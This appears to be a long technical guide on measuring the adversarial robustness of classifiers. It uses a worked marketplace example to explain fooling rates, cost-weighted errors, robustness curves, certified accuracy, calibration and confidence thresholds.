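"Attack success rate" is just as ambiguous. AdvSecureNet's *Evaluation* defines it over only the inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack, which gives 70.0% in the example. In SecML-Torch's *Source code for secmlt.metrics.classification*, the untargeted attack success rate is 1 minus the accuracy on all attacked inputs, which gives 72.0%. The formula in MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.evaluations.attack_evaluation* also gives 72.0%, but the result has a clearer name, "misclassification rate". The OECD's catalogue entry does not specify whether to count inputs that the model misclassified before the attack.

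If the tester provides the correct labels, the "adversarial accuracy" function in Holistic AI's *Source code for holisticai.robustness.metrics.classification._binary_classification* returns the share of initially correct inputs that keep their predicted label. Otherwise, it returns the share of all inputs that keep their predicted label. The counts in the example would give 30.0% with the correct labels and 33.0% without them.

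Documentation doesn't always explain how a rate is calculated. For example, the documentation for Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.utils* describes a function that returns the "percentage of successful adversarial samples" but gives no formula, so the tester has to read the code or try the function on a few inputs with known labels. The operator's best protection is to ask for the five counts in the first table.

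Rates for attacks transferred from one model to another also depend on which inputs are counted. AdvSecureNet's "transferability rate" is the share of altered inputs that fool a second model, out of those that fooled the model the attacker built them on. In its example, 80 of 100 altered inputs fool the first model and 50 of those 80 also fool the second, which gives a rate of 62.5%. A marketplace worried about sellers building attacks on a substitute model would also want the share of all 100 that fool its own classifier. That share is at least 50%, and higher if any of the 20 that failed against the substitute fool the marketplace's classifier.

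### Random noise of the same size

Some labels would change under any disturbance. To find out how many, the tester adds random noise of the same size as the attack's changes to the same photographs and calculates the fooling rate again.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared a universal perturbation with random noise on CaffeNet, limiting both to an L2 norm of 2,000. The perturbation changed the label on 85% of images, while the noise changed it on 10%. The high fooling rate was therefore due much more to the perturbation's direction than to its size.

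To fool a classifier on an image with d pixel values, random noise has to be roughly √d times as large as the smallest change that would fool it. For ImageNet photographs, d is about 150,000, so √d is about 390. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimate that most images need noise of size about 20,000, ten times their perturbation budget.

"Universal Adversarial Perturbations" also used noise to investigate why one pattern works on so many images. For each image, it calculated the direction of the smallest change that would alter the label, and found that these directions had a lot in common. A random combination of the 100 directions that best summarised them changed the label on nearly 38% of new images, compared with 10% for ordinary noise of the same size. An attacker who knows only these shared directions can therefore fool the classifier on many images.

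The noise rate varies between tasks, so a tester can't use the rate from a published study. In Inception ResNet V2, one of the networks Hirano and colleagues tested, noise within the L2 budget changed 16.7% of the labels on skin photographs but only 2.6% on chest X-rays. Under attack, the rates were 94.5% and 78.0%. A high noise rate means the classifier needs attention even if nobody attacks it, because a poor camera might cause some of the same errors. If the attack changes barely more labels than noise does, either the classifier is unusually robust or the attack isn't working, and the tester should check the attack first.

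The noise has to match the attack in actual size as well as in budget. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox has a function that draws noise uniformly from all perturbations within a given budget. This works well under an L2 budget, because with thousands of pixels almost all such noise is close to the maximum size. Under an L-infinity budget, it changes each pixel by only half the budget on average, whereas the fast gradient sign method changes every pixel by the full budget. A fairer comparison uses noise that changes each pixel by the full budget, with the direction chosen at random.

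Some defences add randomness to the classifier, which can then give the same photograph different labels. Because the fooling rate would include these random changes, the tester also needs to submit each unaltered photograph twice and count how often the label differs.

### How far the original label falls

All these rates count every wrong label equally. Mopuri, Shaj and Babu (2020), in *Adversarial Fooling Beyond “Flipping the Label”*, object that confusing two breeds of dog may do no harm, while misreading a stop sign could be disastrous. They ran seven attacks on four networks, using 10,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs, and measured how serious the label changes were.

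Their simplest measure is the fooling rate at rank K, or FR@K. It counts an attack as successful only if the original label drops out of the K labels with the highest scores:

FR@K = (number of inputs whose original label is not in the top K under attack) / N

FR@1 is the ordinary fooling rate, which is 67.0% in the marketplace example. If the original label falls only to second place on 360 of the 670 misclassified photographs, FR@2 is 310 / 1,000 = 31.0%. FR@2 matters if employees check the classifier's two best guesses, because the original label would be missing from their screen for only 31.0% of the photographs.

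Mopuri and colleagues calculated FR@K for values of K from 1 to 100 and summarised each curve by the area under it. An area close to 0 means that the original label stays near the top, and an area close to 1 means that the attack usually pushes it out of the top 100. Four of the attacks show how much the results can differ:

| Attack | CaffeNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
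| DeepFool | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Universal perturbation | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Fast gradient sign method | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Projected gradient descent | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.71 |

DeepFool fooled the networks almost every time, but it nearly always just swapped the top two labels, and it never pushed the original label below third place. This is because DeepFool searches for the nearest point at which the label changes and stops there. Projected gradient descent kept raising the loss within its budget and pushed the original label much further down.

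The 0.02 is therefore a result of how DeepFool works, and a tester who ran DeepFool alone could easily conclude, wrongly, that the networks make only mild mistakes. Averaging over attacks is also misleading. ResNet-152 had the smallest average area of the four networks, but VGG-19 did slightly better under projected gradient descent, the most damaging attack for all of them. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis*, criticises a comparison of defences for this kind of averaging and argues for judging each defence by the most effective attack against it.

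### How different the new label is

A fall in rank doesn't show what the new label is. To measure how far its meaning is from the original's, Mopuri and colleagues used Wu-Palmer similarity, which relies on WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a tree from general to specific:

similarity = 2 × depth of closest shared ancestor / (depth of first word + depth of second word)

If two dog breeds at level 10 of the tree share a parent at level 9, their similarity is 18 / 20 = 0.9. If a breed and a piece of furniture are both at level 10 and their closest shared ancestor is at level 2, their similarity is 4 / 20 = 0.2. The measure, called QI-Wup, is the share of images with a severe change of label, meaning one where the similarity between the old and new labels is below a threshold. Mopuri and colleagues set the threshold above about 95% of the similarities between ImageNet categories, so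 only changes between unusually similar categories count as mild.

They also measured whether the two labels look alike to the network. The last layer has a list of weights for each label, which works like a template for that category. If wᵢ and wⱼ are the lists for labels i and j, their visual similarity is:

similarity = (wᵢ · wⱼ) / (‖wᵢ‖ × ‖wⱼ‖)

The similarity is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they have nothing in common. QI-Vis is the share of images whose similarity is below 0.1.

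Universal perturbations did particularly severe damage on both measures. The dominant labels they produce are often unrelated to the original label. Under one such perturbation, GoogLeNet assigned 50,000 images to only 17% of its categories. The fast gradient sign method had a lower fooling rate than DeepFool but did more semantic damage, so their ranking depends on which of the two rates is used.

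Sometimes the two measures disagree. DeepFool made GoogLeNet confuse brain coral with jackfruit, which look similar but have a Wu-Palmer similarity of only 0.46. Among the networks, ResNet-152 had the least semantic damage and the most visual damage. Visual similarity also comes from the network under test, so if that network represents medicine bottles and perfume bottles similarly, a confusion between them would count as mild. Mopuri and colleagues found that visual similarities between categories were largely consistent across their four networks, but this might not hold for a retrained or defended network.

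For targeted attacks, they suggest counting a near miss as a success if the new label is similar enough to the target. Their printed formula gives 1 when the new label is unlike the target, so a tester who wants to count successes has to reverse the inequality.

### Using the operator's own costs

For the marketplace, a medicine that passes as a sweet is a serious mistake, however close the two are in WordNet or in appearance. The operator can replace the similarity score with a table of costs, with a row for each correct label and a column for each label the classifier might give. The average cost per input is then:

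average cost = sum over all i and j of cost(i, j) × n(i, j) / N

Here n(i, j) is the number of inputs with correct label i that get label j under attack, which the tester can read from the confusion matrix. Because the calculation compares the label under attack with the correct label, a photograph whose label changes from wrong to correct adds nothing to the result. A semantic score that compares the labels before and after the attack could count the same change as severe.

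A classifier with only two labels can make two kinds of mistake, false positives and false negatives. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) multiplies the number of each by its cost and adds the results. The costs are often very unequal. Hirano and colleagues point out that a false positive in a medical diagnosis may cause a patient needless distress, while a false negative may lead to a death. *Is F1 Score Suboptimal for Cybersecurity Models?* (2024) describes a more general version that also weights correct answers. The marketplace could use such a weight to account for the manual check that follows each time the classifier correctly recognises a medicine.

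Suppose the marketplace estimates its costs in euros and sorts the mistakes from the 1,000 photographs into three groups:

| Mistake | Cost of each | Before the attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine labelled as something else | €200 | 2 | 15 |
| Other goods labelled as medicine | €5 | 8 | 105 |
| Any other wrong label | €1 | 90 | 600 |
| All mistakes | | 100 | 720 |
| Total cost | | €530 | €4,125 |

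Under attack, the average cost per photograph rises from €0.53 to about €4.13. Mislabelled medicines make up 2% of the mistakes but 73% of the cost. Another classifier might make 760 mistakes under attack: 5 medicines labelled as something else, 55 other goods labelled as medicine and 700 other mix-ups. Its misclassification ratio would be 76.0%, compared with 72.0% for the first classifier, but its mistakes would cost less, at €1,975.

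The total depends heavily on the 20 or so medicines in the sample. If the tester draws 200 extra medicines and the attacks cause the classifier to mislabel 150 of them, the fooling rate is 75%. Applying that rate to the 20 medicines in an average sample gives the 15 in the table. This figure rests on much firmer evidence than the main sample could provide.

Costs can also vary between inputs with the same label. Misplacing a box of prescription painkillers may be worse than misplacing a box of vitamins, even if both are labeled as medicines. *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (2023) similarly gives mistakes on sensitive examples more weight during training. In a test, the marketplace could give each photograph its own cost based on the product's risk or price.

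Because these totals come from untargeted attacks, they may be too low if an attacker knows which mistakes are profitable. To estimate the worst case, the tester can run a separate targeted attack for each wrong label and record the most expensive mistake that an attack causes. With ten categories, that means nine attacks per photograph. The marketplace could avoid most of this work by running the full set only on medicines, whose sellers have the most to gain from a wrong label.

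## Measuring how much change or effort it takes to fool a model

All of the marketplace's rates so far come from attacks with a single perturbation budget. A different budget would have given different rates and could have changed which of two classifiers looked safer.

### Success at every budget

Suppose a tester attacks two models, A and B, with three L-infinity budgets. The table gives the share of inputs on which the attacks fool each model:

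| Budget | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 10% | 35% |
| 4/255 | 30% | 45% |
| 8/255 | 80% | 60% |

Model A would look more robust in a report that covered only 4/255, and model B would look more robust in one that covered only 8/255. If we draw straight lines between the measured points, the two models are equally easy to fool at about 5.7/255. A is the better choice for an operator whose staff would notice any change larger than 4/255.

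The ranking of real classifiers also changes with the attack budget. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, compared four ways of training a robust classifier on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, had the lowest error rate at a budget of 1/255 (38%) and the highest at 8/255 (92%). The error rate for training with a robust loss rose from 43% to 73%. Yet of 22 robustness papers from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 reported results for only one budget.

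Scionis and colleagues found that 17 of their 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers moved at least five places in the ranking as the L2 budget varied. Some of this movement matters little, because the ranking mostly reflects clean accuracy when the budget is tiny, and nearly all the classifiers fail when it is huge.

Göpfert (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed replacing the single figure with a curve. If dᵢ is the size of the smallest change that fools the model on input i, the curve is:

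success(ε) = (number of inputs with dᵢ ≤ ε) / N

Inputs that the model mislabels without any attack have a dᵢ of 0, so on a random sample the curve starts at the ordinary error rate.

A tester can run a fixed-budget attack at several budgets and plot the success rates as a curve. A change that fits a small budget also fits every larger one, so the true curve can't fall. If the measured curve falls, the attack missed changes at the larger budget that it had found at a smaller one, and the tester should carry the earlier successes forward. Alternatively, the tester can use a minimum-norm attack, which looks for the smallest successful change to each input. Sorting the sizes it finds gives the whole curve from one run. Either way, the measured curve is a lower bound on the true one, like any measured success rate.

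The curve can also show signs that a model has overfit to the budget used in training. On two of the datasets that Risse and colleagues examined, the slope changed close to that budget. They suggest that training may have pushed the points where labels change just beyond the budget, while doing little to protect against larger changes to the input.

*CANARY*, which describes a testing platform for image classifiers, chooses a single budget by raising it until the misclassification rate stops rising much, then lowering it as far as possible without losing successes. This compares attacks fairly, since each gets the budget it needs, but it doesn't measure how large a change an attacker could make without being noticed.

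### The smallest successful change

The median smallest successful change is the budget at which the curve reaches 50%. Linear interpolation between the measured points gives 5.6/255 for model A and 5.3/255 for model B. These medians are almost the same, even though attacks at 2/255 fool B three and a half times as often as A. The tester should therefore also report a lower percentile. The tenth percentile is 2/255 for A and lower for B, which shows that very small changes fool B on many more inputs.

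If the attacks fool fewer than half of the inputs, the median perturbation is unknown, and the report should list it as above the largest budget tested, such as "above 8/255".

Some toolkits print an average called "empirical robustness" instead. Holistic AI's *Metrics* defines it as:

empirical robustness = (1 / number of fooled inputs) × sum over fooled inputs of ‖x′ − x‖ / ‖x‖

The double bars stand for the chosen norm, so each term is the size of the change relative to the size of the input. A higher score is supposed to mean a more robust model, but the average leaves out every input on which the attack failed, which are the inputs on which the model did best.

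Suppose a tester attacks 100 inputs before and after the operator adds a defence:

| | Fooled by a 1% change | Fooled by a 5% change | Not fooled | Fooling rate | Empirical robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100% | 3% |
| After | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50% | 1% |

The defence protects half of the inputs and makes none easier to attack, but the score falls by two thirds. A model that no attack fools gets the lowest possible score, 0.

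The score also depends heavily on the attack. With the fast gradient sign method, all successful perturbations are about the same size under the L-infinity norm, so the average mostly reflects the budget the tester chose. An operator who receives an empirical robustness figure should ask for the fooling rate, the name of the attack and the median perturbation size over all inputs, with each failed attack counted as needing a perturbation larger than the budget.

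### What an attack costs

Sellers on the marketplace can't compute gradients, so their main obstacle may be how many photographs they have to upload before one fools the model. Query counts from white-box tests don't measure this, because they also include backward passes through the model.

The tester can plot success against queries in the same way as success against budget. To get the average cost, the calculation has to include the failures:

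queries per success = queries spent on all inputs / number of successes

Suppose a decision-based attack may use up to 1,000 queries on each of 1,000 photographs. It succeeds on 250 of them, after 240 queries on average, and fails on the other 750 after using all 1,000. That makes 60,000 + 750,000 = 810,000 queries, or 3,240 per success. Reporting only the average over successes, 240, would understate the queries needed per success by a factor of more than 13.

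A seller making 50 uploads a day from each of ten accounts would need about six and a half days per success. At 2 cents per upload, the queries cost €64.80 per success, and the tester should add the price of the accounts and the computing. The operator can then compare the total with what a seller gains from a wrong category.

A sensible attacker would give up on difficult photographs sooner. If 200 of the 250 successes came within the first 300 queries, after 150 on average, a seller who always stopped at 300 would use 30,000 queries on those 200 photographs and 240,000 on the other 800. That is 1,350 queries per success, or €27. The tester should try several stopping points and report the lowest cost per success. This figure applies only to attacks that search by querying the marketplace, because an attack built on a substitute model may need only a few uploads.

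Time is harder to compare between studies because it depends on the hardware, but it can still be useful within one study. *Robust Machine Learning Against Adversarial Attacks* (Silva, 2025) describes an attack on a model that sorts records of network traffic into normal traffic and three kinds of cyberattack. HopSkipJump, a decision-based attack, changed the label of 76 of 100 records. Many of the altered records were impossible, for example with fractions in columns that hold whole numbers. After Silva corrected such values, only 5 records still had a changed label. The run with corrections took almost as long as the one without, so the time per success rose about 15-fold.

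Boundary Attack, another decision-based attack, fell from 73 successes to 9, and its time per success rose nearly eightfold. HopSkipJump took less time per success than Boundary Attack before the correction and more afterwards, though with so few successes the new order may be due to chance. Neither attack limited its search to possible records, so one that kept to valid values throughout might do better.

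### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy is the share of inputs that a model labels correctly and whose label provably stays the same under any perturbation within a stated radius. The radius, like a perturbation budget, is a distance in a particular norm.

A common way to get such proofs for large networks is randomised smoothing. It builds a new classifier whose answer is the label that the original classifier most often gives to noisy copies of the input. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, use a version in which a second network removes most of the noise before the classifier sees each copy. The certification works like this:

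1. Make 100 copies of the image, add random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, and find the most common label.
2. Make another 10,000 noisy copies and count how many get that label.
3. Calculate a lower limit, p, for the label's true share of the votes. Hedayatnia and colleagues accept a risk of 1 in 1,000 that the limit is too high.
4. If p is not above one half, give no answer. Otherwise, calculate the radius.

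The general formula for the radius, which comes from a 2019 theorem by Cohen and colleagues, uses the vote shares of the two most common labels, pₐ and p_b:

radius = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(pₐ) − Φ⁻¹(p_b))

Φ⁻¹ converts a share into standard deviations on the normal curve, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.84 becomes about 1. The second label can get at most 1 − p of the votes, and using that maximum simplifies the formula to σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

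The proof works because changing the image shifts every noisy copy by the same amount. If the change has an L2 size of r, the converted share of the leading label can fall by at most r/σ, and its rival's can rise by at most the same amount. The leading label therefore stays ahead under any change smaller than the radius.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and 9,000 of the 10,000 copies get the label "shoes". The lower limit p is about 0.89, Φ⁻¹(0.89) is about 1.23, and the radius is 0.61. Even if all 10,000 copies had got that label, p would have been 0.9993 and the radius only 1.6. With these settings, the method would therefore give any classifier a certified accuracy of zero at a radius of 2.

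On ImageNet, Hedayatnia and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 74% at an L2 radius of 0.5 and 64% at 1.0, with a clean accuracy of 79%. They certified only 100 images, so the true values could easily be several points higher or lower.

The radius of 0.5 is also small. The altered panda is at an L2 distance of about 2.7 from the original, because each of its roughly 150,000 pixel values moved by 0.007 (0.007 × √150,000 ≈ 2.7). Certified accuracy was 38% at a radius of 2.5 and 29% at 3.0, and reaching those radii required more noise, which lowered clean accuracy to 68%.

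Certification and attacks together put limits on the true robust accuracy:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ robust accuracy under attack

Suppose the marketplace smooths its classifier, and the tester certifies 480 of the 1,000 photographs at an L2 radius of 0.5. The best attacks within that radius leave 610 correctly labelled. The true robust accuracy on these photographs is then between 48% and 61%, apart from the small risk of error in each certificate. For the other 130 photographs, the tester has neither a successful attack nor a proof. More queries might produce successful attacks on some of them, and more noisy copies might certify others.

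Both figures have to use the same norm and refer to the smoothed classifier, since the certificate doesn't cover the original one.

### One score for the whole curve

A buyer comparing 20 classifiers may want one number for each. The simplest is the area under the curve of robust accuracy against budget. This area still depends on a choice of budget, the largest one tested, but the choice is less visible than when accuracy is reported at a single budget. Suppose models A and B make no errors without an attack, and their average robust accuracy between 0 and 8/255 is 66% for A and 59% for B. If the tester continues to 12/255, where the attacks fool A on every input and B on 65%, the averages become 48% for A and 52% for B, so B now ranks higher.

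Scionis and colleagues divide each classifier's area by that of an imaginary best defence, which withstands, for each image, the largest change that any of the compared classifiers withstood. Their score, the Defense Optimality Index, therefore depends on which classifiers are compared, and adding a strong classifier can lower the others' scores. Each norm also needs its own score. They advise buyers to consider which part of the curve matters for their use.

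Certified results have a similar summary, the average certified radius, which counts mislabelled images as 0. It includes every image, unlike empirical robustness, but it can also hide the fact that one method does better at small radii and another at larger ones. On handwritten digits, the SmoothMix method certified 98.2% of images at a radius of 0.5 and 88.3% at 1.25, while one version of Hedayatnia and colleagues' method certified 93.6% and 92.0%.

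CLEVER, short for Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness, estimates the smallest change that would fool a model, without running an attack. It starts with the gap between the correct label's logit and another label's. If the gap is 1 and can't shrink by more than 4 per unit of change to the image, an attacker needs a change of at least 0.25. To estimate how fast the gap can shrink, CLEVER measures its gradient at many random points around the image, takes the largest value from each batch and fits a statistical distribution to these maxima. The image's score is the smallest estimate across all the wrong labels.

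Random points can miss a narrow region where the gap shrinks much faster. If the true slope in the example reached 8, a change of 0.125 might be enough to fool the model, and the score of 0.25 would be double what it should be. Because the score is an estimate, it can't replace certified accuracy as the lower limit.

The best-known objection to CLEVER is that masked gradients inflate it. If a model rounds its inputs, the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Dividing the gap by a slope of zero gives an infinite score, which would mean that no change could fool the model, although a change large enough to cross a rounding step may still fool it.

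Adversarial hypervolume, from Guo, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier*, adds model confidence to the curve. At each of ten budgets, an attack pushes the confidence in the correct label, c, as low as it can. With m categories, that confidence becomes a height:

height = 1 + ln(c) / ln(m), or 0 if the result is negative

The hypervolume is roughly the average height over the budgets. With ten categories, a confidence of 0.5 in the correct label gives a height of 0.70. A confidence of 0.3 gives 0.48, even if the model is wrong because it gives another label 0.6. Guo and colleagues also tried a version based on the correct label's lead over the most likely other label, which scores every wrong answer as 0.

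Both versions give higher scores for confidence as well as for correct answers. In the example with logits of 2, 1 and 0, doubling the logits leaves the label unchanged but raises the model's confidence from 0.665 to 0.867 and the height from 0.63 to 0.87. An operator could raise the score this way without stopping any more attacks.

Guo and colleagues' results show a mismatch of this kind. With L-infinity budgets of up to 8/255, a network with a robust accuracy of 60.3% scored 0.750, while one with 72.4% scored 0.702. Guo and colleagues suggest that the second network may be more cautious. Their calculation assumes that projected gradient descent finds the worst case at every budget, but masked gradients can prevent this.

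Distance-weighted success rates try to give unrealistic successes less weight. Silva's tool, AURORA, which tests tabular models, adds up the typical changes in all the columns, with a penalty for impossible categories, and compares the total with a threshold. Below the threshold, the success rate stays as it is. Up to twice the threshold, it falls in proportion to the excess:

adjusted rate = rate × (1 − 0.9 × (distance − threshold) / threshold)

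At twice the threshold, 10% of the original rate is left. Beyond that, it hardly falls any further.

In the network traffic test, the threshold was 1,277,308 because some columns hold very large numbers. A2PM, an attack designed to produce valid table rows, fooled the model on one record at a distance of 1,800,154, so the adjustment cut its rate from 1% to 0.63%. HopSkipJump, the strongest of the unrealistic attacks, stayed at 76% because its distance was only 802, even though that rate came mostly from impossible records.

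A tester can avoid this by putting the columns on a common scale and counting an attack as successful only if the altered row is valid and within a stated budget. The success rate is then the share of records attacked successfully, and an operator can check any success by looking at the altered row.

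## Reporting model confidence beside the fooling rate

The marketplace could let its classifier decide only the clear cases and send every photograph with a low score to an employee. How well that works depends on how confident the classifier is when an attack fools it. Neither the fooling rate nor the size of the change measures this, so the tester has to save the label and all the softmax scores for each photograph, both before and under attack.

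### Three averages over the fooled inputs

Suppose an attack fools a model on n inputs. For each one, y is the correct label, w is the wrong label the model now gives, and r is the runner-up, the label with the second-highest score. If p(k) is the model's score for label k on the altered input, three averages summarise the scores:

average confidence in the wrong class = sum over fooled inputs of p(w) / n

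average confidence in the true class = sum over fooled inputs of p(y) / n

average gap = sum over fooled inputs of (p(w) − p(r)) / n

In the three-category example near the start, the attack moved the logits to 1, 3 and 0, which gives scores of 0.114, 0.844 and 0.042. The first category is correct, so the confidence is 0.844 in the wrong class and 0.114 in the true class, a gap of 0.730.

DEEPSEC, a platform for testing image classifiers that Ling and colleagues published in 2019, reports all three as ACAC, ACTC and NTE ("noise tolerance estimation"). A wrong answer with a wide gap is more likely to survive a further disturbance, such as the marketplace compressing the photograph.

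The runner-up may be another wrong label. Suppose two wrong labels score 0.50 and 0.45 and the correct one scores 0.05. The gap between the top two is 0.05, so a little noise could easily change the answer, but probably to the other wrong label. Guo and colleagues avoid this problem in one version of their score by using the correct label's lead over the most likely other label. Here that lead is 0.05 − 0.50 = −0.45. The lead is negative whenever the model is wrong, and its size then shows how far the correct label is behind the top one.

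DEEPSEC takes its three averages over successful attacks only. They show how confident the model is when it is fooled, but comparing them across attacks or defences has the same problem as comparing empirical robustness, because each attack and each defence leaves a different set of fooled inputs. Suppose an attack fools a model on 100 photographs, half with a confidence of 0.95 and half with 0.55, for an average of 0.75. A defence then stops the attack on every photograph in the 0.55 half. The average rises to 0.95, although the model is no more confident in any of its remaining wrong answers and is fooled half as often.

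The tester can avoid this by comparing averages only on inputs that fooled the model both before and after the defence. A simpler method is to count the wrong answers at or above a fixed confidence and divide by the total number of inputs. In this example, with a threshold of 0.90, the count is 50 photographs both before and after the defence.

### The same fooling rate at different confidence levels

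DEEPSEC's results for CIFAR-10 show how little the success rate reveals about confidence:

| Attack | Images fooled | Average confidence in the wrong class |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 100% | 0.516 |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack, low setting | 100% | 0.393 |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack, high setting | 100% | 1.000 |
| One step towards the least likely label | 13.4% | 0.768 |

DeepFool stops at the nearest label change, so it leaves the top two labels almost tied. If those two labels share nearly all of the total score, each has a score of about 0.5, which is consistent with the 0.516.

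Carlini and Wagner's attack has a setting, κ, for how far the wrong label's logit must lead all the others for the attack to succeed. At 0, a tie is enough. The average confidence of 0.393 means that the other eight labels shared at least 0.214 on average, since the runner-up can't score more than the winner. With a lead of 20, the confidence in a ten-category classifier is at least 1 / (1 + 9 × e⁻²⁰), which differs from 1 by less than 0.00000002. The same attack on the same classifier can therefore produce mistakes with low confidence or with confidence close to 1, depending on the κ the tester chose.

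The last attack in the table is a targeted version of the fast gradient sign method. Its mean confidence of 0.768 is higher than DeepFool's, but that average covers only the 134 images on which the attack succeeded, and it failed on the other 866. Carlini points out that DEEPSEC later compared this attack with its iterative version on defended classifiers, using only those 134 images for this attack and all 1,000 for the iterative one, which made the weaker attack look stronger.

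The exact figures deserve some caution because Carlini found errors in several of DEEPSEC's attacks and criticised its L-infinity budgets on CIFAR-10, which were three to six times the usual size. DEEPSEC's results also didn't include the variation between runs. When Carlini ran its fast gradient sign method 16 times, the success rate averaged 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. These problems don't affect the contrast between the two settings of Carlini and Wagner's attack, because that contrast follows from how the attack works.

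Average confidence depends partly on the attack, so the report should state when the attack stops. If it stops at the first wrong label, the average may be low even though a longer attack could produce confident mistakes. To measure how confident the mistakes can get, a tester needs an attack that uses its whole budget to raise the wrong label's score.

### Whether a score of 0.90 means 90%

In a perfectly calibrated model, answers with a confidence of 0.90 are correct 90% of the time. The usual measure of how far a model falls short of this is the expected calibration error. The tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers:

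expected calibration error = sum over bins of (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, use ten bins of equal width by default. Three are enough to show the calculation for the marketplace's 1,000 unaltered photographs:

| Confidence | Photographs | Labelled correctly | Accuracy | Average confidence | Difference |
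|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 or more | 895 | 855 | 0.955 | 0.980 | 0.025 |
| 0.70 to 0.90 | 60 | 30 | 0.500 | 0.800 | 0.300 |
| Below 0.70 | 45 | 15 | 0.333 | 0.550 | 0.217 |

The result is 0.895 × 0.025 + 0.060 × 0.300 + 0.045 × 0.217 = 0.050. The classifier is overconfident in every bin, by 5 points on average. Most of the photographs are in the top bin, where the scores are nearly right, so the average is far below the 30-point error in the middle bin.

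Confidence scores can have a low calibration error and still not help separate correct answers from wrong ones. A classifier that is right 90% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.90 has a calibration error of zero, but an employee can't use its scores to decide which answers to check. To measure how well the scores separate the two, the tester needs the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 if the scores are useless for this purpose and 1 if every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one.

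Calibration also holds only for the kind of input the tester measured it on. Suppose that under attack, the model answers 600 of the marketplace's photographs with a confidence of at least 0.90, and 140 of these answers are correct. Accuracy in that confidence range is then 23.3%, compared with 95.5% on unaltered photographs.

Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025) write in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* that modern networks, especially convolutional ones, are often badly calibrated even without an attack. The simplest repair is to multiply all the logits by a positive constant chosen on separate data. Doubling the logits of 2, 1 and 0 raised the confidence from 0.665 to 0.867, and halving them would lower it to 0.506. The first category stays on top because multiplying by a positive number keeps the logits in the same order.

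Rescaling the logits therefore leaves every label unchanged, so the fooling rate, the attack success rate and robust accuracy stay the same. But it changes all the averages in the previous sections. A vendor could halve the logits, show that the average confidence in the wrong class had fallen, and present this as progress, even though the same attacks would still succeed.

Halving the logits can also mislead an operator who uses a fixed threshold, because fewer wrong answers reach 0.90 but fewer correct ones do too. The tester can correct for this by setting each threshold so that the classifier rejects the same share of correct answers. With two labels, rescaling then makes no difference, because the inputs stay in the same order of confidence. With more labels, the order can change somewhat.

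Capelli and colleagues cite research showing that recalibration can also shift the scores of correct and wrong answers in undesirable ways, harm classifiers that were already well calibrated, and work poorly when there is little data to fit it on.

### Refusing answers below a threshold

Suppose the marketplace refuses to act on any answer with a confidence below 0.90 and has an employee look at the photograph instead. The tester's saved scores show what this would do:

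| Photographs | Confidence 0.90 or more | Confidence below 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, right | 855 | 45 |
| Unaltered, wrong | 40 | 60 |
| Under attack, changed from right to wrong | 410 | 220 |
| Under attack, wrong before and after | 50 | 40 |
| Under attack, right | 140 | 140 |

Without the threshold, the attack success rate is 70.0%. With it, 410 of the 630 wrong answers still pass, so 410 / 900 = 45.6% of the attacks succeed. But the threshold also makes the marketplace refuse 45 / 900 = 5.0% of the correct answers it would have given to honest sellers.

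Whether the threshold is worth using depends on how many of the sellers' uploads are attacks. If 10% of 10,000 uploads are attacks, the threshold stops 220 of them and refuses 405 correct answers on unaltered photographs, about two for each attack stopped. If only 1% are attacks, it stops 22 and refuses about 446 correct answers, about 20 for each attack stopped. The threshold also catches 60 of every 100 ordinary mistakes, which may matter more to the marketplace than the attacks.

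The last row of the table shows 140 photographs on which the attack left the correct label in place but lowered its score enough for the marketplace to refuse it. Altogether, 400 of the 1,000 attacked photographs go to employees, compared with 105 of the unaltered ones. A group of sellers could use the attack to overwhelm these employees, even if no wrong label got through.

An operator who wants one figure for the whole arrangement can use the confidence-thresholded robust error. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, proposed it because the ordinary error rate under attack makes no allowance for refusals. For a threshold τ, it is:

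robust error at τ = (inputs that some allowed change turns into a wrong answer with confidence of at least τ) / (inputs that some allowed change gives any answer with confidence of at least τ)

The allowed changes include leaving the input as it is, so the numerator includes mistakes on unmodified inputs. If τ is 0, the model refuses no inputs, and the formula gives the ordinary error rate under attack.

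For the marketplace, the numerator is 410 + 50 = 460, assuming that the 50 include all 40 wrong answers that passed unaltered. The denominator includes the 895 photographs that pass unaltered. If another 25 pass only after an attacker alters them, the denominator is 920 and the robust error is 460 / 920 = 50.0%. Without the threshold, the robust error would be 73.0% (100% minus the stricter robust accuracy of 27.0%).

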